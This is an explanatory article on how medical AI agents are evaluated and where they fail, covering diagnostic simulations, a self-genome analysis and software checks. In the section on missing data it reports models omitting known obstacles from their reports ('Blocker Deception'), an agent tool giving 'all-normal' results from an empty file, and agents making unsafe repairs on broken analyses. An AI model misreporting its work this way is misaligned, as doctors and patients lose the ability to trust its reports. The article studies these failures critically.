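The simulation holds the whole case file and could have revealed the diagnosis too early, so the researchers checked for leaks and found none in the 933 cases. They also tried 880 adversarial prompts and simulated patients who were anxious, paranoid, in denial or unable to speak English, and Topol reports that MIRA still performed well. However, the system gave a subtler hint by returning "N/A" when MIRA or a doctor ordered a test that the real patient never had, which suggests that the hospital's own doctors saw no need for it.

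MIRA and the doctors received the same written reports of scans rather than the images. This made the comparison fair, but it meant a radiologist had already interpreted the images. RadLE 2.0 found that general-purpose models still trail radiologists on hard scans, so MIRA's accuracy would probably be lower if it had to read the CT itself.

### The referees' objections

*Nature*'s published referee reports on the first version of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which called the agent AIDOC, show how much a headline comparison can depend on scoring. On one measure, listing the medicines that patients already took at home, the agent scored 94.6% and the doctors 5.1%. The agent's prompt had told it to list every drug, while the doctors were free to write "continue home meds", a normal hospital instruction that was scored as no match.

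The referees also objected that models from the GPT-4o family had scored the work of an agent built on GPT-4o. A model may give higher marks to writing that resembles its own. At that stage, humans had audited only the model that judged diagnoses. The scoring also did not penalize the agent for ordering too many procedures.

In response, Kather's group checked the AI judges against physicians for diagnoses, procedures and guideline adherence. The published supplement includes these checks and reports precision for procedures, which falls when an agent orders unnecessary ones. The group also added the four board-certified physicians. The first version used six doctors for comparison, four of whom were residents, and none was a board-certified emergency physician.

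Four doctors is a very small sample. If they divided the 311 cases evenly, each handled about 78, so one weak or hurried doctor could account for much of the gap. For example, three doctors at 85% and one at 57% would average 78%. The result shows that MIRA beat these four doctors at this task, not that it beats emergency physicians in general. One referee added that the task suited software better than people, because doctors don't normally work entirely through a record system.

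Other objections concern the patients. Each case had a single known diagnosis from a set of eight, and a referee noted that the researchers had left out patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous. Topol reports that MIRA admitted more patients than the doctors did and attributes this to the absence of financial pressure. But every patient had been sick enough for admission, so an agent that admitted everyone would appear to make every admission decision correctly.

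According to Kather, the group removed only a very small number of cases, in which the record lacked central evidence, for instance because another hospital had done the scan. Removing them makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes fragmented records of a kind that is common in practice and that an agent reviewing years of a patient's history would have to handle.

### AMIE over three visits

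Google's AMIE handles the slower work of outpatient care. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which appeared in *Nature* at the same time as the MIRA study, describes a system of two agents. One runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash and chats with the patient, while the other plans the patient's care. The planning agent searches a library of clinical guidelines and loads up to 256,000 tokens of the most relevant ones. Meanwhile, it drafts four separate plans without using the guidelines. It then combines the drafts, refines them against the full text of the guidelines and adds citations. This takes about 80 seconds, short enough to run during a conversation.

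Actors played patients in 100 scenarios across five specialties, each with three text-chat visits about two days apart. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians handled the same scenarios, and the physicians could consult the guidelines too. Thirty other physicians rated the results. Overall, AMIE's management was non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse than the doctors' by more than a set margin. By the third visit, the ratings favored AMIE:

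| Rating at the third visit | AMIE | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan | 98% | 81% |
| Precise treatment | 95% | 67% |
| Agreement with guidelines | 100% | 86% |

The gap in precision is the largest, and it may have the same cause as the odd medication scores in the first MIRA study. In Topol's example, a doctor wrote "give an antibiotic", while AMIE specified amoxicillin, 500 milligrams three times a day for seven days, and a check for penicillin allergy. The doctor's note is worse as a written plan, but the rating partly reflects how much each side typed, because a doctor who prescribes in a real clinic has to enter the drug and dose anyway. Topol also doubts that closer agreement with guidelines is always good, since many guidelines rest on expert opinion and are meant for the average patient.

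Google's development work shows why human raters were a better choice here than an AI judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared AMIE's plans with reference plans on 20 practice scenarios. For every AMIE design the researchers tested, it preferred AMIE's plans in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average. The researchers attribute this partly to AI judges' bias toward AI-written text, which supports the referees' concern about MIRA.

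A sample plan in the supplement shows the quality of AMIE's plans better than the ratings do. The invented patient has an undiagnosed pheochromocytoma, an adrenal tumor that releases stress hormones and raises blood pressure. AMIE ordered the right hormone tests, proposed a CT or MRI if they were positive, and planned a referral to a surgeon. But Google's researchers note that it didn't recommend genetic testing, which could be appropriate because these tumors often run in families. It also didn't explicitly consider whether the patient's blood pressure was already an emergency.

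The medication test, RxQA, has 600 questions based on US and UK drug references, with input from board-certified pharmacists. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 58%, and doctors who could look things up scored 48%. AMIE still got about four in ten wrong. MIRA's prescribing was near-perfect, but it was choosing drugs for eight common emergencies, while the harder RxQA questions are meant to be difficult. Prescribing for a patient with a rare disease and nine existing prescriptions is probably closer to those harder questions.

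Actors are a more demanding test than a model that answers from a file, because they can react to a clumsy question. But they work from a complete and consistent script, whereas real patients forget what they took, miss appointments and return with an unrelated problem. Two days is also too short for most treatments to succeed or fail, so any change between visits had to come from the script. A small feasibility study has since tested AMIE with real urgent-care patients, with supervisors watching every conversation.

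### MAI-DxO and the cost of a diagnosis

Microsoft's MAI-DxO takes into account the cost of medical tests, which the other two evaluations largely leave out. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The agent or doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A separate model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. For example, it refuses a request for "blood work" but provides the results of a complete blood count.

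At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" to requests for tests that weren't in the original case. The researchers dropped this reply because it hinted at which lines of inquiry were wrong, a weakness that MIRA's "N/A" still has. The gatekeeper now generates a fictional result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

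MAI-DxO uses one model to play five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks for invalid orders and inconsistencies. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

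In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In its first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital and asked the patient, who admitted drinking the sanitizer. Targeted tests confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795.

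| Preprint results, 2025 | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 alone accounts for most of the gap between the agents' 85% and the doctors' 20%, the comparison that drew the most attention. With no spending limit, the simulated panel raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. Its clearer benefit for o3 was saving money, since on a limited budget it matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. The costs are rough estimates that combine $300 per visit with one US health system's price list, and they leave out discomfort,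 delay and the risks of invasive tests.

The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. They did only the 56 newest cases, while the agents did all 304. The agents tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the result. It matters more that the doctors could not use search engines, AI models or any other online medical source. Nori and colleagues set this rule because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But it meant the doctors had to work from memory, while the model had been trained on a large amount of medical literature.

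The peer-reviewed version of the MAI-DxO study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, tested physicians with and without references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. Access to references reduced the agent's advantage from about four times the physicians' score to a little over twice. The doctors again worked alone, so the study didn't compare MAI-DxO with specialist teams.

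The new version also has a set of more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. These cases address the objection that the journal's puzzles are unlike ordinary patients' cases. However, Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the simulated panel's gains are limited in emergency situations, which weakens the case for using it. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best.

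Test costs are harder to compare across the two versions. A cheaper setting reached 81% on the complex cases. EconoTimes reports that this setting cost less than half as much as comparison systems, while IT之家 reports that MAI-DxO's costs were a half to a third of the doctors'. These costs are simulated, and no hospital has yet achieved the savings. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

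### Why gathering information lowers accuracy

Most earlier tests gave a model all the facts at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) contrasts this with MAI-DxO, which uses each answer to decide what to ask for next. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) converted medical exam questions into conversations, with one model as the doctor, one as the patient, one supplying test results and one judging the diagnosis. For some models, accuracy fell to less than a tenth of their accuracy on the original questions. Exam scores only weakly predicted how well models did in conversation.

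GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy depended heavily on how many questions it could ask. It reached the right diagnosis in 52% of cases with 20 exchanges, but only 25% with 10. Accuracy was slightly lower with 30 exchanges than with 20, perhaps because the model had more text to work through. Accuracy also fell from 52% to 46% when Mixtral played the patient instead of GPT-4.

Simulated patients can also be too cooperative. Schmidgall and colleagues told models to act out biases, such as distrusting a doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation, and GPT-4's accuracy fell by no more than four points. But in tests of gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to play the part in 25 of 215 conversations. A small drop in accuracy may therefore mean that the simulated patient wasn't very difficult, so MIRA's results with paranoid or anxious patients also call for caution.

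GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy varied widely across three of these simulations. It got 24% of diagnoses right on AgentClinic's MIMIC cases, 49% on the *New England Journal* cases, and 88% when run as MIRA, also on MIMIC cases. MIRA's better tools probably explain part of the difference, and its restriction to eight well-documented conditions probably explains much of the rest. A hospital can learn little from a simulation's accuracy figure without a description of the cases, the tools and how the simulated patient answers.

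The same caution applies to the human scores. Three physicians who took the AgentClinic test averaged 54%, with a reported spread of 28.5 points either way. They worked under the same limits as the models and had to type their questions to a machine. They had not learned to take a history that way.

### Are the results already out of date?

A common reply to all these objections is that the tested models are old. Topol calls the models behind MIRA and AMIE "already obsolete". *AgentClinic* appeared in April 2026, but the best general-purpose model it tested was Claude 3.5. In a separate study on emergency patients, OpenAI's o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Smithsonian Magazine quotes a comment that o1, released in late 2024, is now "kind of like ancient history".

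The reply is persuasive about reasoning. If GPT-4o could do this well with good tools, a current model should do better, and AgentClinic's very low scores probably don't reflect how current systems would perform. MAI-DxO's results with newer models support this, although its best score on the complex cases fell from 85.5% in the preprint to 83% in *Science*. The settings may have differed. Newer models are also more likely to have seen the cases in training, because all 304 date from 2017 to 2025.

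But even with a better model than GPT-4o, the MIRA test would still need scans instead of radiology reports, patients with nothing seriously wrong, and more doctors. The comparison with doctors can also become outdated, because physicians now use AI models at work. It is increasingly more useful to compare an agent alone with a doctor who has one. Topol argues for randomized trials that compare AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together, but expects them to be slow to arrive.

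### From a complaint to a whole record

None of these studies gave an agent a genome file or a full set of raw scans together with years of notes. MIRA could open documents from earlier visits only in the 23 pancreatic cancer cases out of 574. AMIE worked from its guidelines and what the patient typed, and MAI-DxO received findings in plain language, one request at a time.

The simulations also test a different task from reviewing a whole record. In a simulation, the agent starts with a complaint and very few facts, and has to work out what to ask. An agent reviewing a whole record has to find the one relevant clinic letter, variant or scan slice among thousands of harmless ones, sometimes without a complaint to guide it. Success in the simulations is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent can review records well.

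The studies are most informative about what an agent should do after it notices something. In the invented case of the woman with lung cysts, an agent that behaved like MAI-DxO in the hand sanitizer case would have asked her whether the collapsed lung was really hers before proposing anything else. Asking takes little effort, but an agent that only reads files can't do it, so the harness would need to let the agent question the patient or the doctor.

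The MAI-DxO and MIRA studies offer almost no evidence about false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease the patient didn't have. Every patient in the MIRA study had needed hospital admission. A person who gives an agent a genome and an old MRI may have no serious disease, but the files will still contain rare variants and odd-looking spots. A test closer to that situation would add raw scans and variant files to a simulated record system like MIRA's, include many people with nothing wrong, and count how often the agent correctly reported finding nothing.

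## How these analyses go wrong

No published study appears to have run that test, but people have begun giving agents their own genomes. In *Vibe analyzing my genome*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Bloom (2026) describes asking agents what might explain a history of bipolar disorder, inflammation and strong reactions to drugs. The agents ran on Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, far newer models than those in most published studies. Bloom, who knew little genetics, guesses that the agents did in a dozen hours what would take a specialist weeks, mostly because of the programming involved. The agents also made serious errors. In several cases, the files already contained the information needed to avoid the error, or the same models supplied it when Bloom asked for criticism.

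### A story built from common variants

The models first proposed about 50 genes related to Bloom's symptoms, and the list grew to about 100. They grouped the genes by function, such as inflammation, the body clock and drug metabolism, and found altered genes in every group. One variant put an early stop signal in IDO2, which the models described as a bridge between inflammation and the brain. Other variants disrupted splice sites in NFKB1, a regulator of inflammation, and PER3, a body-clock gene. Bloom writes that "at last, my entire life made sense."

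Bloom then asked for a harsh review, like one a lab head might give a student's project, and the explanation did not hold up. Every gene in it had at least one of four problems. Some of the variants were extremely common, and ClinVar listed several as benign. Some had only a single report of harm, and others were in genes with tiny effects.

The same method would have produced a plausible genetic explanation for almost anyone's illness. If one person in twenty carries a damaging-looking variant in any given gene, a search of 100 genes will find about five such variants in an average healthy person. A model trained on much of the medical literature can connect five genes to nearly any illness. The agents did not check how often people without the illness carry the same variants.

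A related error survived the review. The agents calculated that only about one European in 23,000 shares Bloom's results in four drug-metabolism genes, by multiplying the frequency of each result:

0.044 × 0.042 × 0.25 × 0.095 ≈ 0.000044

Adding two more genes brought the figure to one in 129,000, although 88% of Europeans share Bloom's result for one of those genes and about 20% share it for the other. Multiplying enough frequencies makes anyone's combination look rare. For example, someone who matches half the population at each of 20 independent genes has a combination found in about one person in a million. Bloom doubts that the genes are independent, but even a correct figure would measure only how rare the combination is, and rarity has no bearing on how strongly the combination affects the response to drugs.

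### A skipped quality check

After the review, the agents searched the whole genome instead of a chosen list. They filtered five million variants down to 27 that were very rare and likely to disrupt a gene. The most exciting candidate was a variant that shifts the reading frame of SYN2, a gene linked to bipolar disorder and to the response to lithium.

The change turned out to be a sequencing error. Only 3 of the 37 DNA fragments covering that position showed it. If Bloom had inherited it from one parent, the chance of seeing it in three or fewer fragments would be about one in 16 million. All three fragments also came from the same strand of DNA, though that would happen by chance one time in four. DRAGEN, the software that produced the variant file, had flagged the row because so few fragments showed the change, but the agents' program had not checked the flag.

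Searching for rare, damaging variants makes this kind of error more likely to reach the short list. Reading errors are often absent from databases of healthy people, so they look rare, and an error that adds or removes a letter inside a gene usually shifts the reading frame, so it looks damaging. Errors can therefore be a large share of the last 27 rows even if they are a tiny share of the original five million. The agents had already removed 29 false calls in another gene, GBA1, which has a nearly identical non-working copy that causes alignment errors, but they missed this simpler kind of error.

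A similar problem occurs with data from wearable devices. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* describes a columnist's test of an early version of ChatGPT Health. His resting heart rate appeared to swing whenever he got a new watch, which suggests the watches measured it differently, but ChatGPT treated the swings as changes in his health. It also relied heavily on the watch's estimate of fitness, which independent researchers found to be 13% too low on average.

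### A confident choice between conflicting signals

Bloom ran a blind test to find out whether the drug-metabolism results were meaningful. New sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 received the genetic results without Bloom's drug history and predicted Bloom's response to 88 drugs. Bloom already knew the actual response to 18 of them.

One was diazepam, a sedative that the enzymes CYP2C19 and CYP3A4 help to clear. Bloom has a very fast version of CYP2C19, which should shorten the drug's effect, and a slow version of CYP3A4, which should prolong it. GPT-5.4 rated the evidence as mixed. Claude predicted that the fast enzyme would dominate, making the effect weaker and shorter. But diazepam had left Bloom groggy for 24 to 36 hours. A doctor who trusted Claude's prediction might have raised the dose of a drug that already lasted too long.

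Models can also be confidently wrong when the evidence points in one direction. The body needs another enzyme, CYP2D6, to activate codeine, and Bloom's works at reduced capacity. Both models therefore predicted with high confidence that codeine would relieve Bloom's pain less than usual, but it worked normally.

Asking the same question several times can reveal an unreliable judgment that a single answer would not. ChatGPT Health first gave a newspaper columnist's heart an F, but its grades ranged from F to B when he repeated the question. Claude's ranged from C to B−. His own doctor considered him at very low risk of a heart attack. OpenAI told the newspaper that it could not reproduce the wide swings.

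### What one person's results can show

Of the 18 drug predictions, 6 or 7 were fully right and 3 to 5 were partly right. For two more drugs, one model was right and the other wrong. Bloom considers this impressive and wishes the predictions had been available decades earlier.

The result is weaker than it looks. Bloom reacts strongly to many drugs, so a rule that always predicted "stronger than usual" might also have scored well, but Bloom didn't test one. Several successes depended on a single variant in CYP3A4, which makes them closer to one correct prediction than to four. Others were easy to get right, since both models expected no genetic problem with lithium or alcohol, as would a doctor with no genetic data. Bloom also doubts two of the recorded reactions, including one that counted as a full success.

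Even if the 18 drugs were independent, 6 or 7 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 16% to 61%. The test also doesn't measure how well the models would do for another person, whose unusual genes might have poorer evidence behind them.

When their predictions failed, the models offered new explanations. Claude first suggested that the unexplained sensitivity came from genes missing from the analysis, then that several slow enzymes together have a larger effect than each has alone. The second idea is plausible, but neither model had raised it before seeing the results, so the same 18 drugs can't confirm it.

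Bloom's self-reported case is good evidence that such errors can happen, and it includes enough detail to show how. But a single case can't show how often agents make them. People who write about their genomes are probably more curious and persistent than most, and someone who accepted the first explanation would not have found any errors to report.

### Something important left out

Studies of many patients can measure how often AI advice is dangerous. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases from ten specialties in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The models recommended what to do next. Physicians, most of them specialists, had rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm taking or omitting them could cause. An error counted as severe only if all the physicians who rated that action agreed that it was.

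| | Cases with at least one severe error | Severe errors across 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on each measure | 8.7% | 11.8 |
| Worst model on each measure | 22.2% | 40.1 |
| Always recommending only reassurance | 28.6% | 29 |

Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Some of this reflects the list of possible actions, since omissions would have made up 63.9% even if the recommendations had been random. Models that recommended very little tended to be less safe because they missed necessary steps. When Wu and colleagues changed the prompt so that GPT-5 recommended more, its safety score rose, but the same change lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already recommending a lot.

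The last row of the table suggests that doing nothing also harms people, which is a fair reply to critics of AI advice. Every model made severe errors in fewer cases than constant reassurance would have. The worst models still made a larger total number of severe errors, because they could make several in one case. Ten internists worked on a sample of 30 cases with their usual references but no AI. Their safety score was 9.7 percentage points below the best model's and 19.2 points above the weakest models'.

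That score combines errors of different severity:

case safety = 1 − min(S, total weighted errors) / S

Here S is the weight of one severe error, so a single severe error reduces a case's score to zero, as do enough milder ones. The model's overall score is the average of its case scores.

Scores rose when one model wrote the recommendations and one or two others revised them to reduce harm. The five best three-model teams scored 8.0 points higher than the five best single models, though that doesn't mean 8 fewer severe errors per 100 patients. Teams did better when their models came from different companies, probably because such models are less likely to make the same omissions. The gain from combining models may be exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried more than 140 combinations and only about 30 single models, and the best five of a larger group will look better partly by luck.

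These were 2025 models answering a single written question, and the ratings measured potential harm, not injuries to patients. Eight models, several of them also tested, drafted the list of possible actions. If all eight left out a necessary step, the scoring probably left it out too.

Omissions are hard to notice in a summary that looks thorough. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, October 2026) reports that a study in *Nature* found safety gaps in 17% of the agent's summaries, although the agent did better than Google's Gemini model. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) probably describes an earlier version of the study. In that paper, an agent built on Gemini 2.0 combined health questionnaires, wearable data and laboratory results for 30 people. Five doctors rated the agent's summaries as comprehensive 96.4% of the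 time, compared with 64.2% for Gemini alone. If the 17% also comes from 30 summaries, about five had safety gaps, and the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

In another of Heydari and colleagues' tests, ordinary users rated the agent's answers as trustworthy 96.9% of the time, compared with 38.7% for Gemini alone. But they rated the agent slightly lower than Gemini on whether its answers were grounded in the person's data (95.6% against 98.6%). Looking trustworthy is evidently not the same as being faithful to the data, and users may find trustworthiness easier to judge.

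The columnist's doctor ordered a blood test for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease. Neither ChatGPT Health nor Claude had suggested the test, and ChatGPT sometimes ignored recent blood results it already had.

### Missing data that nobody reports

Sometimes an agent can't do part of the analysis because the data are missing or unusable, and its report may not mention this.

Bloom's sequencing company supplied files for structural variants (large rearrangements of DNA) and copy-number changes (missing or extra stretches), but the files had headings and no data. The agents tried to rebuild them from the raw sequence and failed because their reference genome didn't match the company's. Bloom knew about this failure but accepted it until a reader pointed out that such changes can have large effects in psychiatric conditions. The Boston child with psychosis was diagnosed with one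 such change, a deletion on chromosome 22. A program that simply counted the rows in Bloom's files could have reported "no deletions found", which would have been literally true but badly misleading because the files contained no data.

The agents handled another gap worse. They calculated polygenic scores for seven conditions from the variant file. Many scores count copies of the reference letter, but the file omits positions where both of a person's copies match the reference. If a score adds 0.05 for each copy, such a position should contribute 0.10, but a simple program adds nothing. Some tools fill the gap with an estimate, which can also be wrong. A model had described this problem in a code comment but left it unsolved. Bloom didn't notice the problem until the same reader raised it.

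The agents later reviewed the scores and found other weaknesses. Most of the scores came from studies too weak to predict much about one person. Bloom had been puzzled by a near-zero score for a condition that clearly runs in the family, but a low result was unsurprising with such weak scores.

Newer models haven't solved this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the problem titled "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card describes the omitted obstacles as "known", so the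 models had run into them and left them out of their reports.

Neither test was about medicine, and OpenAI says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions. The finding still matters for patients' records, where missing files are common. An agent that can't open an old CT may compare the new scan only with the old written report. If it doesn't disclose this, a doctor will assume it compared the images.

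### A thirtyfold risk of melanoma

Collison is much more enthusiastic than Bloom, calling the agents' findings on his genome "by far the most useful preventative medical advice" he has ever received. The agents suggested that he probably has a predisposition to melanoma 30 times higher than average. He can now have his skin checked more often, and he mentions supplements he believes counteract his mutations. He estimates that the analysis cost less than $100, on top of a few hundred dollars for sequencing.

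Collison also acknowledges that the agents sometimes jump to conclusions or skip steps, and that users must monitor their reasoning and steer them. Bloom's first explanation and the SYN2 error fit that description. But users can correct only the skipped steps they notice, and Bloom missed some until another person with experience of genome analysis commented.

Collison gives no baseline for the figure of 30, which makes it hard to interpret, and doesn't name the genes involved. A relative risk compares a person's chance of disease with that of another group. The absolute risk is the chance itself, which depends on the group and the time period. The lifetime risk of melanoma is roughly 2% for Americans overall and 3% for white Americans. The shorter-term figures in this table are rough assumptions for a middle-aged adult.

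| Average risk | 30 times the risk | 30 times the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% over a lifetime | 90% | 48% |
| 2% over a lifetime | 60% | 38% |
| 0.3% over ten years | 9% | 8% |
| 0.025% in one year | 0.75% | 0.74% |

The last two columns differ because many genetic studies report odds ratios, which people often read as risk ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 3% risk gives odds of 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying those odds by an odds ratio of 30 gives 0.93, which converts back to a risk of 0.93/1.93, or 48%. Confusing the two ratios hardly matters for a rare event, but it makes a large difference over a lifetime.

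Thirty times the lifetime melanoma risk of white Americans would be about 90%, so if that is what Collison's agents meant, the figure is probably wrong. It may instead be an odds ratio, or it may come from studies of families chosen because many members had melanoma, which tend to exaggerate the risk for other carriers. An agent could also reach it by multiplying several modest risks. Five variants that each double the risk multiply it by 32, but only if their effects are independent. The comparison group also matters, because a fair-skinned person has a higher risk than the average American even without any unusual variant.

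None of this shows that Collison's risk is low. More frequent skin checks are sensible across much of this range and do little harm. The claim about supplements needs much stronger evidence, ideally from trials showing that they prevent melanoma in people with the same variants.

Bloom's agents made their most serious errors in how they carried out the analysis. Topol and Collison object that studies of medical AI test outdated models, but these agents were recent, and a stronger model might still skip a check that nobody asked for.

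### False alarms in healthy people

Every patient in the study by Wu and colleagues had a problem that a doctor wanted advice about, so the main danger was missing something. In a healthy person there is usually nothing to miss, and an agent that reports everything suspicious will raise mostly false alarms.

Suppose an agent checks 100,000 healthy-looking people for a disease that affects 1 in 1,000. It detects 99% of those who have the disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. Of the 100 affected people, it flags 99. Of the other 99,900, it flags 999. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the disease:

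99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

About ten of every eleven alarms are false, even though the test is right 99% of the time. The result depends heavily on who takes the test:

| People affected | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

The first row might describe patients whose symptoms already suggest the disease. An agent that performs well for them could be nearly useless for healthy people, even with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. General-purpose models are unlikely to have a false-positive rate as low as 1% on scans, given how often they report nonexistent findings on normal X-rays.

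An agent that reviews a whole record also looks for many diseases at once. If it checks for 100 unrelated conditions with a false-positive rate of 1% for each, a healthy person has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

A false alarm can cause harm even if a later test corrects it. The follow-up may involve radiation from a CT scan, or a biopsy that causes bleeding or infection. A needle biopsy of the lung can make the lung collapse. Follow-up scans often reveal other harmless abnormalities, which lead to more tests, worry and expense for the patient. The scans can also find a real but slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble, and treating it brings risks with no benefit. If the suspected condition is genetic, relatives may go through the same process.

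In the example, 999 people without the disease need follow-up. If they all have an invasive test and 1% suffer a serious complication, about ten are harmed. If early treatment improves the outcome for one in ten of the 99 people correctly identified, about ten benefit. Whether screening is worthwhile then depends on how serious the disease and the complications are, and whether a safer follow-up test exists.

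## Software checks that catch errors before a clinician sees them

A false alarm does the least harm if software stops it before anyone orders a test. Software could have stopped several of the errors in *Vibe analyzing my genome*. The harness is the natural place for such checks because it can run ordinary code before, during and after the model's analysis, and that code behaves the same way regardless of the model's conclusions.

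### Checking the files first

Before the agent starts, the harness can check whether the files belong to the patient. If the record describes a woman and the variant file contains a lot of Y-chromosome data, someone has probably mixed up two samples. If both parents' genomes are available, software can also count the variants that neither parent has. The Japanese study found about 72 per child, while a child paired with the wrong parents would have many thousands. For scans, code compares the name, number and birth date in each DICOM header with those in the record. These tests can miss a swap between two unrelated women whose parents gave no samples, and they can't detect another person's history in the right patient's notes, such as the stepbrother's collapsed lung in the invented case.

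The next check is on the genome build, the version of the reference sequence. GRCh37 and GRCh38 are both in common use and number positions differently. K-Dense's *Genomic Coordinates*, a set of instructions for agents, treats a coordinate as a number, the convention for writing it and the build. For example, the variant that most often disables CYP2C19, a gene that affects the response to clopidogrel, is at position 96,541,616 of chromosome 10 in GRCh37 and 94,781,859 in GRCh38. An agent that uses the position from the wrong build will miss the variant and may report a normal response to the drug.

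Code can easily catch the use of the wrong reference genome build. Each row of a variant file includes the reference letter at that position, so the harness can compare 20 rows with the build it plans to use. All 20 letters match if the build is right, but each has about a one-in-four chance of matching if it is wrong, so the chance of 20 matches is about one in a trillion. The rows should come from several chromosomes, because a few stretches have the same numbering in both builds.

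The harness also needs to check whether the sequencing machine measured the relevant gene. An ordinary variant file can't show this, because it usually omits unread positions as well as normal ones. A longer format, the gVCF, distinguishes the two. Illumina's *Callability Report* defines callability as the share of known reference positions with a genotype call that passed the quality filter. If 940 of a gene's 1,000 coding positions pass, the agent can rule out small variants at those 940 and should report the other 60 as unknown.

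HL7's *FHIR 25296*, a request to change a standard format for sharing genomic reports, proposed a field for the parts of a region where software could make no call. The working group approved a modified version by 14 votes to none. High callability doesn't rule out a large deletion or a misalignment like the one that affected Bloom's GBA1 results.

An early version of ClawBio, an open library of genomics programs for agents, had no effective check for missing data. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) reports that one ClawBio program returned "all-normal" results and recommended doses for 51 drugs from an empty file. A computational biologist found the fault during an audit. When Corpas and colleagues repeated the test on the current version with empty, malformed and content-free files, it stopped with an error every time.

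A model can't be relied on to stop when an analysis is beyond repair. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Adam Cribbs describes *FlowBench* (unrelated to the visual test of the same name), which tested 23 models on biological data. In part of the test, agents were given broken analyses, some of which couldn't be fixed. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on those, correctly stopping in 75% of cases and never making an unsafe repair. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs in 50%, so the analysis ran to the end on invalid data. Models that reason at length were among the least safe. Cribbs recommends file checks that run independently of the model, so that it can't approve its own broken work.

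### Fixed programs instead of the model's memory

Once the files pass, the harness can limit how much of the analysis the agent designs itself, since agents still do this poorly. LatchBio's *VariantBench* (2026) tested agents on 118 tasks in finding and interpreting variants. The two best combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Pi, passed 42.1% of attempts.

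Choosing the right programs seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Cribbs found that most models planned an analysis almost perfectly when the prompt named the programs, but every model scored between 44% and 57% when it gave only the biological goal. The most expensive model cost nearly 800 times as much as the cheapest and was no better at planning from the goal alone. A laboratory can fix the list of programs in advance so that the models don't have to make the choice they handle worst.

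The same applies to medical knowledge. Corpas's *What Is Agentic Genomics?* summarizes a preprint that tested eight leading models on 110 drug-response cases, with 13,200 attempted evaluations. Models were accurate when they received the prescribing guidelines as structured rules, whether they applied the rules themselves or ran them as code. They did less well when they searched the guidelines' ordinary text. In cases where a patient must not take a drug, searching the text increased the most dangerous kind of error.

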